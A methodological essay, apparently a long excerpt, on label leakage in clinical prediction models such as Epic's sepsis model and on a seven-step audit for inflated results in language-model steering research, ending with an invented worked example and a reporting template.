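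Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for a new score without the drugs. There seems to be no published reply, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.870 depended on them. In their own example, they used data on COVID-19 patients to predict admission to intensive care with and without information about mechanical ventilation, which usually begins after admission. Without that information, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. They write that no statistical method can identify leakage, which is true in that someone has to know what the inputs mean, but a statistical ranking exposed the blood-pressure drugs.

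Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues ran this kind of removal test on a larger scale in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026). They used 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. With 39 inputs, all ten models, from logistic regression to large pretrained networks, scored between 0.8905 and 0.8933.

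Bin Tareaf and colleagues then removed two inputs that they considered consequences of the heart attack: a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest CT scan. Every model's score fell by about 0.05, to between 0.8395 and 0.8440. Comparing the ten models would not have revealed the leakage, because they all benefited from it almost equally.

But such a drop doesn't prove leakage, since removing a genuine risk factor also lowers the score. Angina can come before a heart attack, and asking whether someone has ever had each condition doesn't show which came first.

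### The Epic sepsis model before and after treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version, according to Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays.

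The two sides disagreed partly about when sepsis begins. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind the lower figure, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but the two sides defined the onset and timing differently. The definition matters because doctors often act before a patient meets the formal criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria for Sepsis-3, a widely used definition.

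Epic's first sepsis model included antibiotics among its inputs, so it could raise a patient's risk score because a doctor had already begun treatment. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model's accuracy depended on signs that treatment had begun. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and used the highest risk score each patient had received before a cutoff.

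The study used three cutoffs. The latest was discharge, by which time many patients had already received a diagnosis. The second was the moment a patient met the sepsis criteria. The earliest also excluded everything after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which can indicate that a doctor suspects sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

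Kamran and colleagues also built a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. The table includes results for Epic's second version, which is discussed below.

| Model | Up to discharge | Before the sepsis criteria | Before doctors' first relevant order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Baseline without orders | not reported | 0.60 | 0.51 |
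| Epic, second version, at four health systems | not reported | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 |

The first version was no better than chance before doctors acted. Its drop from 0.62 to 0.47 wasn't entirely due to losing clues from orders, because an earlier cutoff also leaves less information about the patient. The baseline didn't use orders and still fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of the effect of Epic's greater dependence on doctors' actions. Even the baseline may have depended on them somewhat, because suspicion can also lead staff to measure vital signs, as Yang, Jiao and colleagues note.

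Blood cultures had the largest effect of any single order. The AUROC was 0.53 with the cutoff at the culture order and 0.61 with the cutoff at the order for fluids. Kamran and colleagues point out that doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had reported patient benefits from the same model. The low AUROC and the reported benefits could both be real, since an alert that comes after the first test order might still speed up treatment.

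Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUROC fell by only about 0.02 when they moved the cutoff from the Sepsis-3 criteria to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the second version still uses medication records, so including treatment among the inputs doesn't by itself mean a model depends heavily on it.

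Doctors were receiving the new model's alerts during Wong and colleagues' test, which complicates the results. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a lactate test, the model would appear to have detected sepsis before the doctor did, even though the doctor might have ordered the same test without the alert. Running the model without showing doctors its alerts would avoid this problem. The model discriminated well, but at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

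### Labels computed from the inputs

In some datasets, the label is calculated from the same information the model receives. Ben Ammar and Karamti audited two public autism screening datasets, on which other researchers had reported accuracies above 95%. Each record contains ten questionnaire answers, their total score, a few personal details and a label for autistic traits.

For the 1,054 toddlers, the label was positive whenever the total was above 3 and negative otherwise. A model that predicts this label from the ten answers has only learned to add them up. Among the 6,075 older children and adults, nobody with a total below 6 had a positive label, but 1,076 people with 6 or more had a negative one.

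Ben Ammar and Karamti combined the datasets and removed inputs in steps. The table gives the AUROC of the best model each time.

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the total score | 1.000 |
| Questionnaire answers and personal details | 0.946 |
| Personal details only | 0.766 |
| Personal details only, toddlers | 0.615 |
| Personal details only, older children and adults | 0.733 |

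The last two rows show that even 0.766 is too high. In the toddler data 69% of the labels are positive, compared with 30% in the other dataset, so a model can predict labels better by using age to work out which dataset a person came from. The score is lower within either dataset alone, where this clue is missing. Patient ID numbers gave entrants a similar advantage in the 2008 KDD Cup.

The label is also only a questionnaire result, not a diagnosis of autism. A steering researcher could create a similar circularity by using the same automatic classifier to label the training texts and score the steered model. The vector could then raise the score by triggering the classifier's quirks.

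Less exact versions of this problem are common in research on chronic kidney disease. Doctors diagnose the disease largely from creatinine in the blood and albumin in the urine, so a model that receives these measurements from the same visit mostly repeats the diagnosis. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies and found that only 46 clearly predicted a later outcome, while 122 identified disease that was already present. Detecting existing disease can be useful, but success at it doesn't show that a model can give early warning.

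*CardioMeta* (2026) found that models of diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease all scored substantially higher when their inputs included the measurements that help define the disease. It recommends that researchers report which measurements, medications and past diagnoses appear in both the label and the inputs.

### Different observation windows

Leakage can also arise from how much of each patient's record the researcher includes. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) describe a common example in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. A researcher uses the records of patients with sepsis from admission until sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis have no such endpoint, so she uses the records of their whole stay. These full-stay records include events typical of recovery, such as coming off a ventilator, so a model can learn that patients who are about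 to go home don't have sepsis.

Even the length of the record can reveal the label. In Kamran and colleagues' data, patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, with the middle half between 1 and 37 hours. Patients without it stayed a median of 86 hours, with the middle half between 52 and 149. If the logarithms of both times follow normal distributions, these ranges imply standard deviations of about 2.68 and 0.78. A model that simply ranked patients with shorter records as more likely to have sepsis would then have an AUROC of

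$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 86 - \ln 5}{\sqrt{2.68^2 + 0.78^2}}\right) \approx \Phi(1.02) \approx 0.85$$

without any medical information. Kamran and colleagues didn't train a model on records cut this way, so the calculation shows only how strong the clue could be.

Unequal windows can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model's risk scores are random and independent, and the researcher uses each patient's highest score. The probability that a patient with $m$ scores has a higher maximum than one with $n$ scores is $m/(m+n)$. At three predictions an hour, 5 hours gives 15 scores and 86 hours gives 258, so the AUROC would be $15/273$, or about 0.05, instead of 0.5.

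The real effect would be far smaller because one patient's scores are usually similar from hour to hour. It might still explain why Epic's first model had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly below chance, if patients without sepsis had more time to reach a high score. Researchers can avoid the problem by assessing each prediction separately. Wong and colleagues also did this for the second version, checking whether sepsis followed within four hours, and found an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86.

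If the positive texts in a contrast set for steering are consistently longer than the negative ones, the set has a problem similar to unequal windows, and the average difference could include a direction for length.

### Why avoiding future information isn't enough

The usual advice for preventing leakage is to follow the "no time machine" rule and use no information from after the moment of prediction. Davis and colleagues argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) that this rule isn't nuanced enough. They propose considering a prediction's cadence, perspective and applicability, which are roughly how often the model makes a prediction, whether it looks ahead or back, and which patients and decisions it is for.

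Whether a model can use an input depends on when it makes its prediction and what the prediction is for. A model that makes a single prediction on admission can't use a lactate result from the third day of the hospital stay, while a model that updates every 20 minutes can use it from the third day onwards. A hospital can use discharge codes to count last year's infections, but not to warn a doctor about a current one, because the codes don't exist until the patient is discharged. An antibiotic order is a poor input for a model meant to find patients nobody suspects of having sepsis, but it may be a good one for deciding which patients already under treatment need intensive care.

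The rule can therefore be too strict when applied mechanically, so Davis and colleagues discuss examples of appropriate as well as inappropriate leakage. The rule can also be too lenient, since the blood-pressure drugs and many of the antibiotic orders were already in the record when the models made their predictions. Lasko and colleagues add that fever and a rapid heartbeat may appear before the formal onset of sepsis but when the illness is already obvious to a doctor.

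Removing everything with a late timestamp doesn't eliminate all leakage. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that such filters can miss indirect signs of a coming discharge in doctors' earlier notes. Some records also seem to be from earlier than they are. Hospitals mark certain diagnoses as "present on admission", but Ramadan and colleagues explain that staff add this mark after assigning the diagnosis codes. They recommend relying on when the system stored each piece of information.

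Researchers disagree about whether a model's reliance on a doctor's earlier suspicion counts as leakage. Kamran and colleagues say it does. Yang, Jiao and colleagues reserve the term for information that isn't available at the time of prediction, and treat dependence on clinical judgement as a separate problem that leakage checks won't detect. They cite models, covering about 42.9 million hospitalisations, that used only administrative data and records of what care teams did. These models performed nearly as well as published models with full records, even without laboratory results, vital signs or notes.

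Under Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich's definition, doctors' orders are leakage in a model meant to alert doctors before they suspect sepsis, but not in one that ranks patients whom doctors are already treating.

### Doctors' suspicions and answer-built interventions

When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order goes into the patient's record. A model that predicts sepsis from that record can appear to detect the condition early when its prediction is based partly on the doctor's suspicion. Similarly, building a separate steering vector from each question's correct answer adds information about that answer to a model's activations, which can make the model appear able to produce the answer without that information.

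However, the doctor doesn't know the correct answer when she orders the antibiotic. Her suspicion comes from examining the patient and may be wrong, and once she has placed the order, a model in ordinary use can take it into account. No user could build the researcher's vector for a new question, so using the vector is harder to justify than using an antibiotic order.

In most of the clinical cases, information that revealed the outcome was already in the model's inputs, so a developer might find the leak by asking when and why each input was added to the patient's record. In steering, the input is often just the question, and the answer leaks in through the method used to build the intervention, so reviewing the inputs alone would miss it.

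For the same reason, the 40% that Ramadan and colleagues found can't be used as an estimate for steering research, because it depends on how hospitals produce billing codes and how researchers use them. Kamran and colleagues' approach is easier to apply. They kept the model and the hospital fixed and excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions. A steering researcher could similarly keep the model and questions fixed and withhold the scored answers from every step before the model responds.

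## How to audit and report a representation-engineering result

Seven steps, taken in order, should catch most of the problems that inflate steering scores. Most of the checks come from published studies, but nobody seems to have run all seven on the same result, so the full sequence is an untested proposal.

### Step 1: record every use of a correct answer

The researcher lists every step at which a correct answer influenced the work. Each entry gives the step, the items whose answers she used, and what she derived from them. Building the contrast pairs and scoring the model are obvious entries. It is easier to forget ranking the attention heads, fixing the sign of an axis, dropping questions that looked faulty, or deciding to stop trying new settings. Using the answer to a scored item for anything other than scoring is a leak.

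The list reveals per-item vectors and oracle gating, which a check for overlapping items misses. It takes perhaps an hour if the researcher writes it as she works, and far longer if she has to reconstruct it later from old code. She can automate part of the audit by keeping the answers in a separate file that the program running the test questions can't open. A vector that depends on a test answer then produces an error message instead of a high score.

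This exact arrangement seems untested in steering research, but it has precedents. For SteerCheck, Luo and colleagues stored a hash (a short code that changes if the file does) of every direction before they looked at any test output. Ramadan and colleagues propose a similar statement for clinical models, listing when each variable becomes available.

### Step 2: split the items before computing any vector

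The unit to split by is whatever will be new when someone uses the method. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people. In steering research, the unit is usually a question or the fact behind it, so all paraphrases and answer options of one question belong in the same part of the split.

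Copies of the label can also appear in unexpected places. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, finetuned two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two versions by their activations with an AUROC above 0.999. As a control, Zolfaghari finetuned two more versions on random data unrelated to honesty, and the probes separated those almost perfectly too.

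Part of the reason was duplicate activations. Zolfaghari had averaged each activation over all the tokens in a text, and short or formulaic texts sometimes produced identical or nearly identical averages. Ordinary cross-validation split these copies between the training and test folds, so a probe could succeed by matching a test item to its copy in the training data. Zolfaghari confirmed this by searching for bit-for-bit identical activations, then kept each cluster of copies in a single fold.

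The corrected AUROC was still between 0.99 and 1.00, so the duplicates, though a real flaw, can have raised the original score by only about 0.01. Finetuning evidently leaves a trace that a probe can detect whatever the training data contain, and splitting the data differently does not remove it.

Having related items in the training and test sets doesn't always change the score much. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audited detectors that judge whether a case breaks a rule, and found that 68% of the test cases shared a rule with a training case. Removing those cases left the overall AUROC at about 0.96. In one domain it fell from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31 test cases remained there. The standard error is therefore about 0.09, and the drop is suggestive at most.

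Splitting by group takes almost no computing time, though it can leave a small test set, as in that domain. Searching for duplicates takes more care. In layers where one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, even unrelated texts can have very similar activations, so it is safer to look for exact matches and compare the texts themselves.

### Step 3: choose every setting on validation items

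The researcher chooses the layer, strength, sign and stopping point using only validation items, so that the reported result isn't inflated by picking the best of many test scores. The stopping point is when she stops looking for a better version or, for an intervention trained by gradient descent, the number of training steps. Choosing these settings on validation items worked in Raj's experiment, where the effect hardly changed between validation and new questions.

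Labelled items used to choose an intervention's settings can't contribute to the final score. Some settings can be chosen without labels. Luo and colleagues set the strength using only unrelated text. For their main experiments, Gao and colleagues fixed the strength at 0.8 and chose the layer by its depth. Settings chosen this way may be worse than tuned ones, but they can't be fitted to the test.

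### Step 4: rerun everything with shuffled answers

In a shuffled-label control, the researcher reassigns the correct answers at random and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and any decision about which items to steer. The researcher then scores the model against the random answers. A procedure without label leakage or selection on the test items should score at chance. A procedure that builds a vector from each item's own answer would still score close to 100%, and one that picks the best of 320 useless settings on 200 test items could reach about 60%.

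This control avoids the weakness of SteerCheck's flipped-pair comparison because the researcher scores the rebuilt vector against random answers, so any resemblance to the original vector won't raise its score. If the shuffled answers keep the original share of As, however, a push towards A still raises the score, so the fair comparison is with the score from always answering A.

The most detailed evidence on what shuffling can detect comes from biomedical data. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents a software package that checks prediction models for leakage, and tests it on 9,000 artificial datasets, some clean and the others each with one of four leaks added on purpose. The table gives the share of datasets in which the shuffling test was significant at the 5% level.

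| Information added to the inputs | No real signal, 100 cases | No real signal, 1,000 cases | Real signal, 100 cases | Real signal, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6% | 57% | 100% |
| Average outcome of the same patient's records | 85% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Average outcome of the same laboratory batch | 89% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| The outcome itself with some noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
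| A later value of a biomarker | 9% | 6% | 65% | 100% |

When the data contained no real signal, the test reliably found three of the four leaks. It missed the fourth, a later biomarker value, because a biomarker unrelated to the outcome doesn't help predict it, whenever it is measured. When the data contained a real signal, the test also flagged clean datasets, including all of those with 1,000 cases.

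This happened because, in the simulations, Korkmaz trained each model once, kept its predictions, and shuffled only the labels used for scoring. That tests whether the predictions are related to the labels, which is true of any model that works. The package normally retrains the model for each shuffle, but doing so 200 times per dataset would have increased the running time from about 75 minutes to more than 100 hours.

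Retraining on shuffled labels isn't enough to detect a leak that entered before training. For example, an input column might contain each patient's average outcome, computed from the true labels. If the analyst shuffles the labels but leaves the column unchanged, the column no longer predicts them, so the retrained model scores at chance and the leak goes unnoticed. She has to recompute the column from the shuffled labels. For steering, this means shuffling the answer file and rebuilding the contrast pairs from it instead of reusing a finished vector.

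Whether the test detects a leak also depends on how the data are split. In another simulation with no real signal, the test detected the batch leak 98% of the time under three kinds of split, but only 2% of the time when each fold consisted of whole batches. The leak was still present in that case, but the split had removed the comparison that would have revealed it.

Some problems survive even a complete rerun. Duplicates are one, because copies that receive different random answers no longer help a probe. Giving all the copies of an item the same random answer restores the leak and makes it visible. A difference in style between positive and negative texts is another, since it disappears when the labels are shuffled. Zolfaghari's shuffled-label probes scored between 0.495 and 0.500, which looks reassuring. Yet when the questions were reworded, the real probe's AUROC dropped to between 0.52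 and 0.59. (The models in that test may have been finetuned with different settings, which could account for some of the drop.)

This step takes the most compute because each rerun repeats the entire search for a layer and strength. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 reruns, since the smallest possible p-value with $B$ reruns is $1/(B+1)$. A smaller search takes less compute, but the original result must come from the same smaller search.

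### Step 5: test for a push towards one label

A vector can pass all the checks so far and still do little more than favour one answer. Three tests can check for this. The researcher can keep the vector fixed and reassign the answer letters, as in Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. She can also steer items the model already answers correctly, as in Cross-Rule Transfer, including some whose correct answer is the one the vector pushes against. Finally, she can compare steering with a label-bias baseline, which adds a constant to one letter's logit and leaves the activations unchanged.

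The baseline needs no extra runs of the model, because the researcher can add the constant to logits she has already saved. She should choose the constant using validation items, like any other setting. If the baseline does as well as the vector, the result is no evidence that the vector improved the model's judgement. Scoring each two-option question in both orders doubles the number of runs. For four options, moving the right answer through each of the four positions is a reasonable substitute for testing all 24 orders.

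A lower score with new letters might only mean that the model handles the new format poorly. Gao and colleagues therefore checked first that the unsteered model could follow each assignment of letters, and in their most detailed comparison they required a pass rate of 80%.

Researchers have used all three tests on real steering vectors, so this step has the best direct evidence. There is less evidence about how to repair a vector that fails. Yuan and Vlachos suggest three repairs but don't test them: balancing the labels in the successful and failed groups, removing the part of the vector that points along the labels' output directions, or adding examples with swapped labels.

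### Step 6: report oracle results as upper bounds

Per-item vectors and gating by the answer key can be useful for diagnosis, but their scores belong in a separate table, labelled as upper bounds, with the score for ordinary steering beside them. The same applies to a score that counts a question as solved if any of several attempts was right. Yuan and Vlachos describe their gated result as an upper bound.

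This step corrects the interpretation of the result without changing the calculation, and it needs at most one extra run without the gate. Readers may learn very little from the bound, because anyone who knows which answers to two-option questions are wrong can reach 100% accuracy by reversing them.

### Step 7: run once on sealed items

The last step is a single run on items not yet used in the project. Before opening them, the researcher fixes the vector, the settings, the scoring program and the comparison she will report. It helps if someone else holds the answers. The run catches overfitting that the earlier steps missed, including the gradual kind that comes from looking at the same test set for months. It doesn't catch a fault that the new items share with the old ones, such as an uneven answer key.

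Luo and colleagues followed a strict version of this, with written decision rules and a record of every failed run. They repeated their anti-sycophancy experiment on 1,024 new items from a fact-checking dataset. Steering reliably moved the logits in the intended direction in only one of three models, and accuracy didn't clearly improve in any.

A sealed run can still go wrong for ordinary reasons. Luo and colleagues had to correct a programming error in another experiment after gaining access to the sealed items but before they had any formal results, and they disclosed this. A researcher who does the same should report what she changed and when. If she had seen the scores before making the change, she needs new items.

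### What existing checklists cover

Three existing tools, designed for other kinds of research, cover much of this. Kapoor and Narayanan designed model info sheets for scientific studies that use a model's accuracy as evidence. The researcher has to argue that the test data stayed separate at every stage, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases come from the population the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan write that most such papers make none of these arguments in full.

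The argument about inputs is the weak point for a steering experiment, because a researcher could truthfully call the question a legitimate input while adding a vector that contains the answer. Researchers would also need to use the sheet to justify everything that changes the model's activations while it runs.

*REFORMS* is a longer checklist of 32 items that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. Its questions cover how researchers chose and tuned the final model, whether every processing step used only training data, and how they handled duplicates. These closely match steps 2 and 3. *REFORMS* excludes research that aims to develop machine learning methods, which includes most steering papers, but notes that parts of the list could still help there. It has no question about reassigned labels or about interventions that depend on the item being scored.

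The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 main items to report in studies of clinical prediction models. One is the number of participants and outcomes in each analysis, including tuning and evaluation, and another is enough detail for outsiders to run the model. A steering paper that reported the equivalent information would be much easier to audit.

TRIPOD+AI requires that no participant appear in both the training and the evaluation data. An experiment with per-item vectors can meet that rule and still leak every answer, because the leak occurs within the evaluation data. Collins and colleagues stress that their checklist is for reporting and doesn't measure a study's quality, so researchers could complete it honestly for a study with leakage.

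*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer instrument made for AI evaluations, includes questions about how researchers separated pilot, tuning, evaluation and holdout items, and what rules governed changes to the items or scoring after the split. Those questions fit steps 3 and 7 better than anything in the older lists.

### An invented steering paper, audited

Suppose a paper reports that a steering vector raises a model's accuracy on two-option science questions from 60% to 85%. The researcher built the vector from 600 questions and tested it on 400 others. The figures are invented but consistent with each other.

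The record from step 1 shows two leaks. The researcher tried 320 combinations of layer and strength and reported the one with the best test score. She also steered the model only on the 160 test questions it had got wrong, and the vector corrected 100 of them. When the auditor reruns this procedure with shuffled answers, the average score is 70%. Always answering A would score 65%, because 65% of the right answers are A, so the remaining five points must come from the leaks.

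The auditor now fixes one problem at a time:

- **Gating.** Steering all 400 questions still corrects the 100 errors, but it also turns 36 right answers wrong. The score is 304 out of 400, or 76%. The right answer to all 36 of those questions was B, which suggests a push towards A.
- **Related questions.** Ninety of the 600 building questions concern a fact that also appears in the test. Rebuilding the vector without them gives 75%.
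- **Choice of settings.** The auditor sets aside 110 of the remaining 510 questions for validation, builds the vector from the other 400, and chooses the layer and strength again. The score is 73%.
- **Answer letters.** With the options swapped in every test question, the steered model falls from 73% to 63%. The unsteered model rises from 60% to 68%, because it had leaned towards B. Averaged over both orders, the scores are 68% with steering and 64% without.
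- **Label-bias baseline.** Adding a constant to the logit for A, chosen on the validation questions in both orders, brings the unsteered model to 65%.

The auditor then repeats the shuffled-answer control on the corrected procedure, and the score averages 50% across both orders. Finally, the auditor runs the procedure once on 600 sealed questions, where steering scores 67% and the baseline 65%.

| Version of the result | Comparison score | Score with steering | Gain in points |
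|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 60% | 85% | 25 |
| Every question steered | 60% | 76% | 16 |
| Related questions removed | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| Settings chosen on validation questions | 60% | 73% | 13 |
| Both option orders | 64% | 68% | 4 |
| Compared with the label-bias baseline | 65% | 68% | 3 |
| Sealed questions | 65% | 67% | 2 |

Whether the last two points are real is uncertain. Suppose steering and the baseline differ in correctness on 20% of the sealed questions. Counting each question once, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

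$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{600}} \approx 0.036$$

so the gain lies somewhere between −1.6 and 5.6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points would take about 3,900 questions. The audit therefore doesn't show that the vector is useless. It shows that the published figure is no evidence of a 25-point improvement, and that 600 questions are too few to settle whether there is a small one.

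The amount each correction removes depends on the order in which the corrections are made. If the auditor had balanced the letters first, removing the gate would have lowered the score by a different number of points. Korkmaz gives the same warning about a real case, in which models predicted three-year survival in ovarian cancer from gene activity. A careful analysis scored an AUROC of 0.610 and a deliberately leaky one scored 0.810. Dropping a filter on the genes added 0.072, letting patients from the same study appear on both sides of the split added 0.035, and including the leaky inputs added 0.093. Dropping the filter was a legitimate modelling choice, so part of the difference wasn't leakage.

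### A short reporting template

A steering paper could include the following table, filled in here for the corrected version of the invented result.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Type of intervention | One fixed vector, added for every question |
| Items that built it | 400 questions, with right answers used for the contrast pairs |
| Items that chose the settings | 110 questions; 320 combinations of layer and strength tried |
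| How the items were split | By fact, before any vector was computed; searched for duplicate texts and activations |
| Other uses of correct answers | Constant for the label-bias baseline, chosen on the same 110 questions; final scoring |
| Shuffled-answer rerun | 19 reruns from the answer file; average 50% on 400 test questions in both orders |
| Share of each answer | A is right in 65% of the test questions as written; scored in both orders |
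| Items already answered correctly | Number that steering turned wrong, listed by right answer |
| Label-bias baseline | 65% on the sealed questions |
| Upper bounds | 85% with gating by the answer key, from the original version |
| Sealed run | 600 questions, one run: 67%, a gain of 2 points over the baseline (−1.6 to 5.6) |
| Files | Code, vector, item lists for each part, and saved logits |

Most entries are numbers or files that another person can check. "Not done" is an acceptable entry, and more useful than an empty row.

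### Small datasets

Researchers with only 100 questions may object that they can't spare any for validation or a sealed run. Nested cross-validation is the usual answer. An outer set of folds measures performance, and within each outer training set an inner set of folds chooses the settings. With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $|\Lambda|$ settings, Baygin and colleagues give the number of model fits as

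$$K_o\,(K_i\,|\Lambda| + 1)$$

Five outer folds, four inner folds and 320 settings require 6,405 fits. This is feasible because fitting a contrastive vector only means averaging stored activations, whereas training a network for each fit would be prohibitive. Running the steered model takes the most time. Each outer fold leaves 80 questions to score once at every setting, for a total of $5 \times 80 \times 320 = 128{,}000$ short runs, plus 100 for the final scores. At 50 questions a second, this takes about 43 minutes.

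The result describes the procedure rather than a single vector, since every outer fold has its own vector and settings. It is still based on 100 questions, so the margin of error stays wide. Baygin and colleagues point out that nesting adds little when the method is fixed in advance and the test set is large. A researcher with few questions can similarly take the layer and strength from earlier work on other data and use ordinary cross-validation.

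### Cost

Not every result needs all seven steps. An exploratory experiment that nobody will cite doesn't need a sealed run. The record of answers and the swapped options take little enough work to use every time, and in the invented example they exposed the two largest sources of inflation. The shuffled-answer rerun is most useful when the procedure is complicated and the researcher can't be sure from reading the code where the answers are used.

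### Contamination

No data split can make test questions new to a model that saw them in training. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of work in radiology, raises this problem for language models in general and notes that TRIPOD+AI doesn't fully fit these models.

Contamination may inflate the reported gain as well as the unsteered score, because a vector could make the model more likely to give an answer it has memorised. The resulting gain would disappear on unfamiliar questions. The shuffled-answer control can't detect this, because the model never memorised the random answers.

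The best protection is to write the sealed questions about facts that arose after the model's training data ends. Generating questions is easier. Yuan and Vlachos generated theirs from templates and used different names in each part of the split, which makes memorised answers unlikely but the questions artificial. Where neither is possible, the researcher should say that the gain may be specific to questions the model has seen.

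### Checklists that nobody follows

A researcher can fill in a template without having done what it describes. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an incorrect info sheet could falsely reassure reviewers, and that nobody can verify one without the code and data. They report that the sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers where they had found it, but they already knew where the errors were. This suggests that the sheets contain the right questions, but the original researchers might not have answered them correctly.

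Publishing files is more reliable than promising to share them. *REFORMS* cites a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share their data on request, and 93% of them did not. Checklists may lead more researchers to publish their code and data. About half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included both in 2018. The proportion rose to over 75% the next year, when the conference introduced a checklist that recommended sharing them. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

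Having the code doesn't guarantee that anyone can run it. The editors of one special issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers from the authors' materials, and succeeded with 7. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* reviewed 23 language-model studies against TRIPOD-LLM, a version of the medical checklist for language models, and found that the studies often left out prompt details and seldom shared code.

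The most useful safeguard for steering papers may be to publish the item lists and saved logits along with the vector. A reader can then check for overlapping questions, count the correct answers for each letter and compute the label-bias baseline in a few minutes, without a GPU and without relying on the researcher's account.
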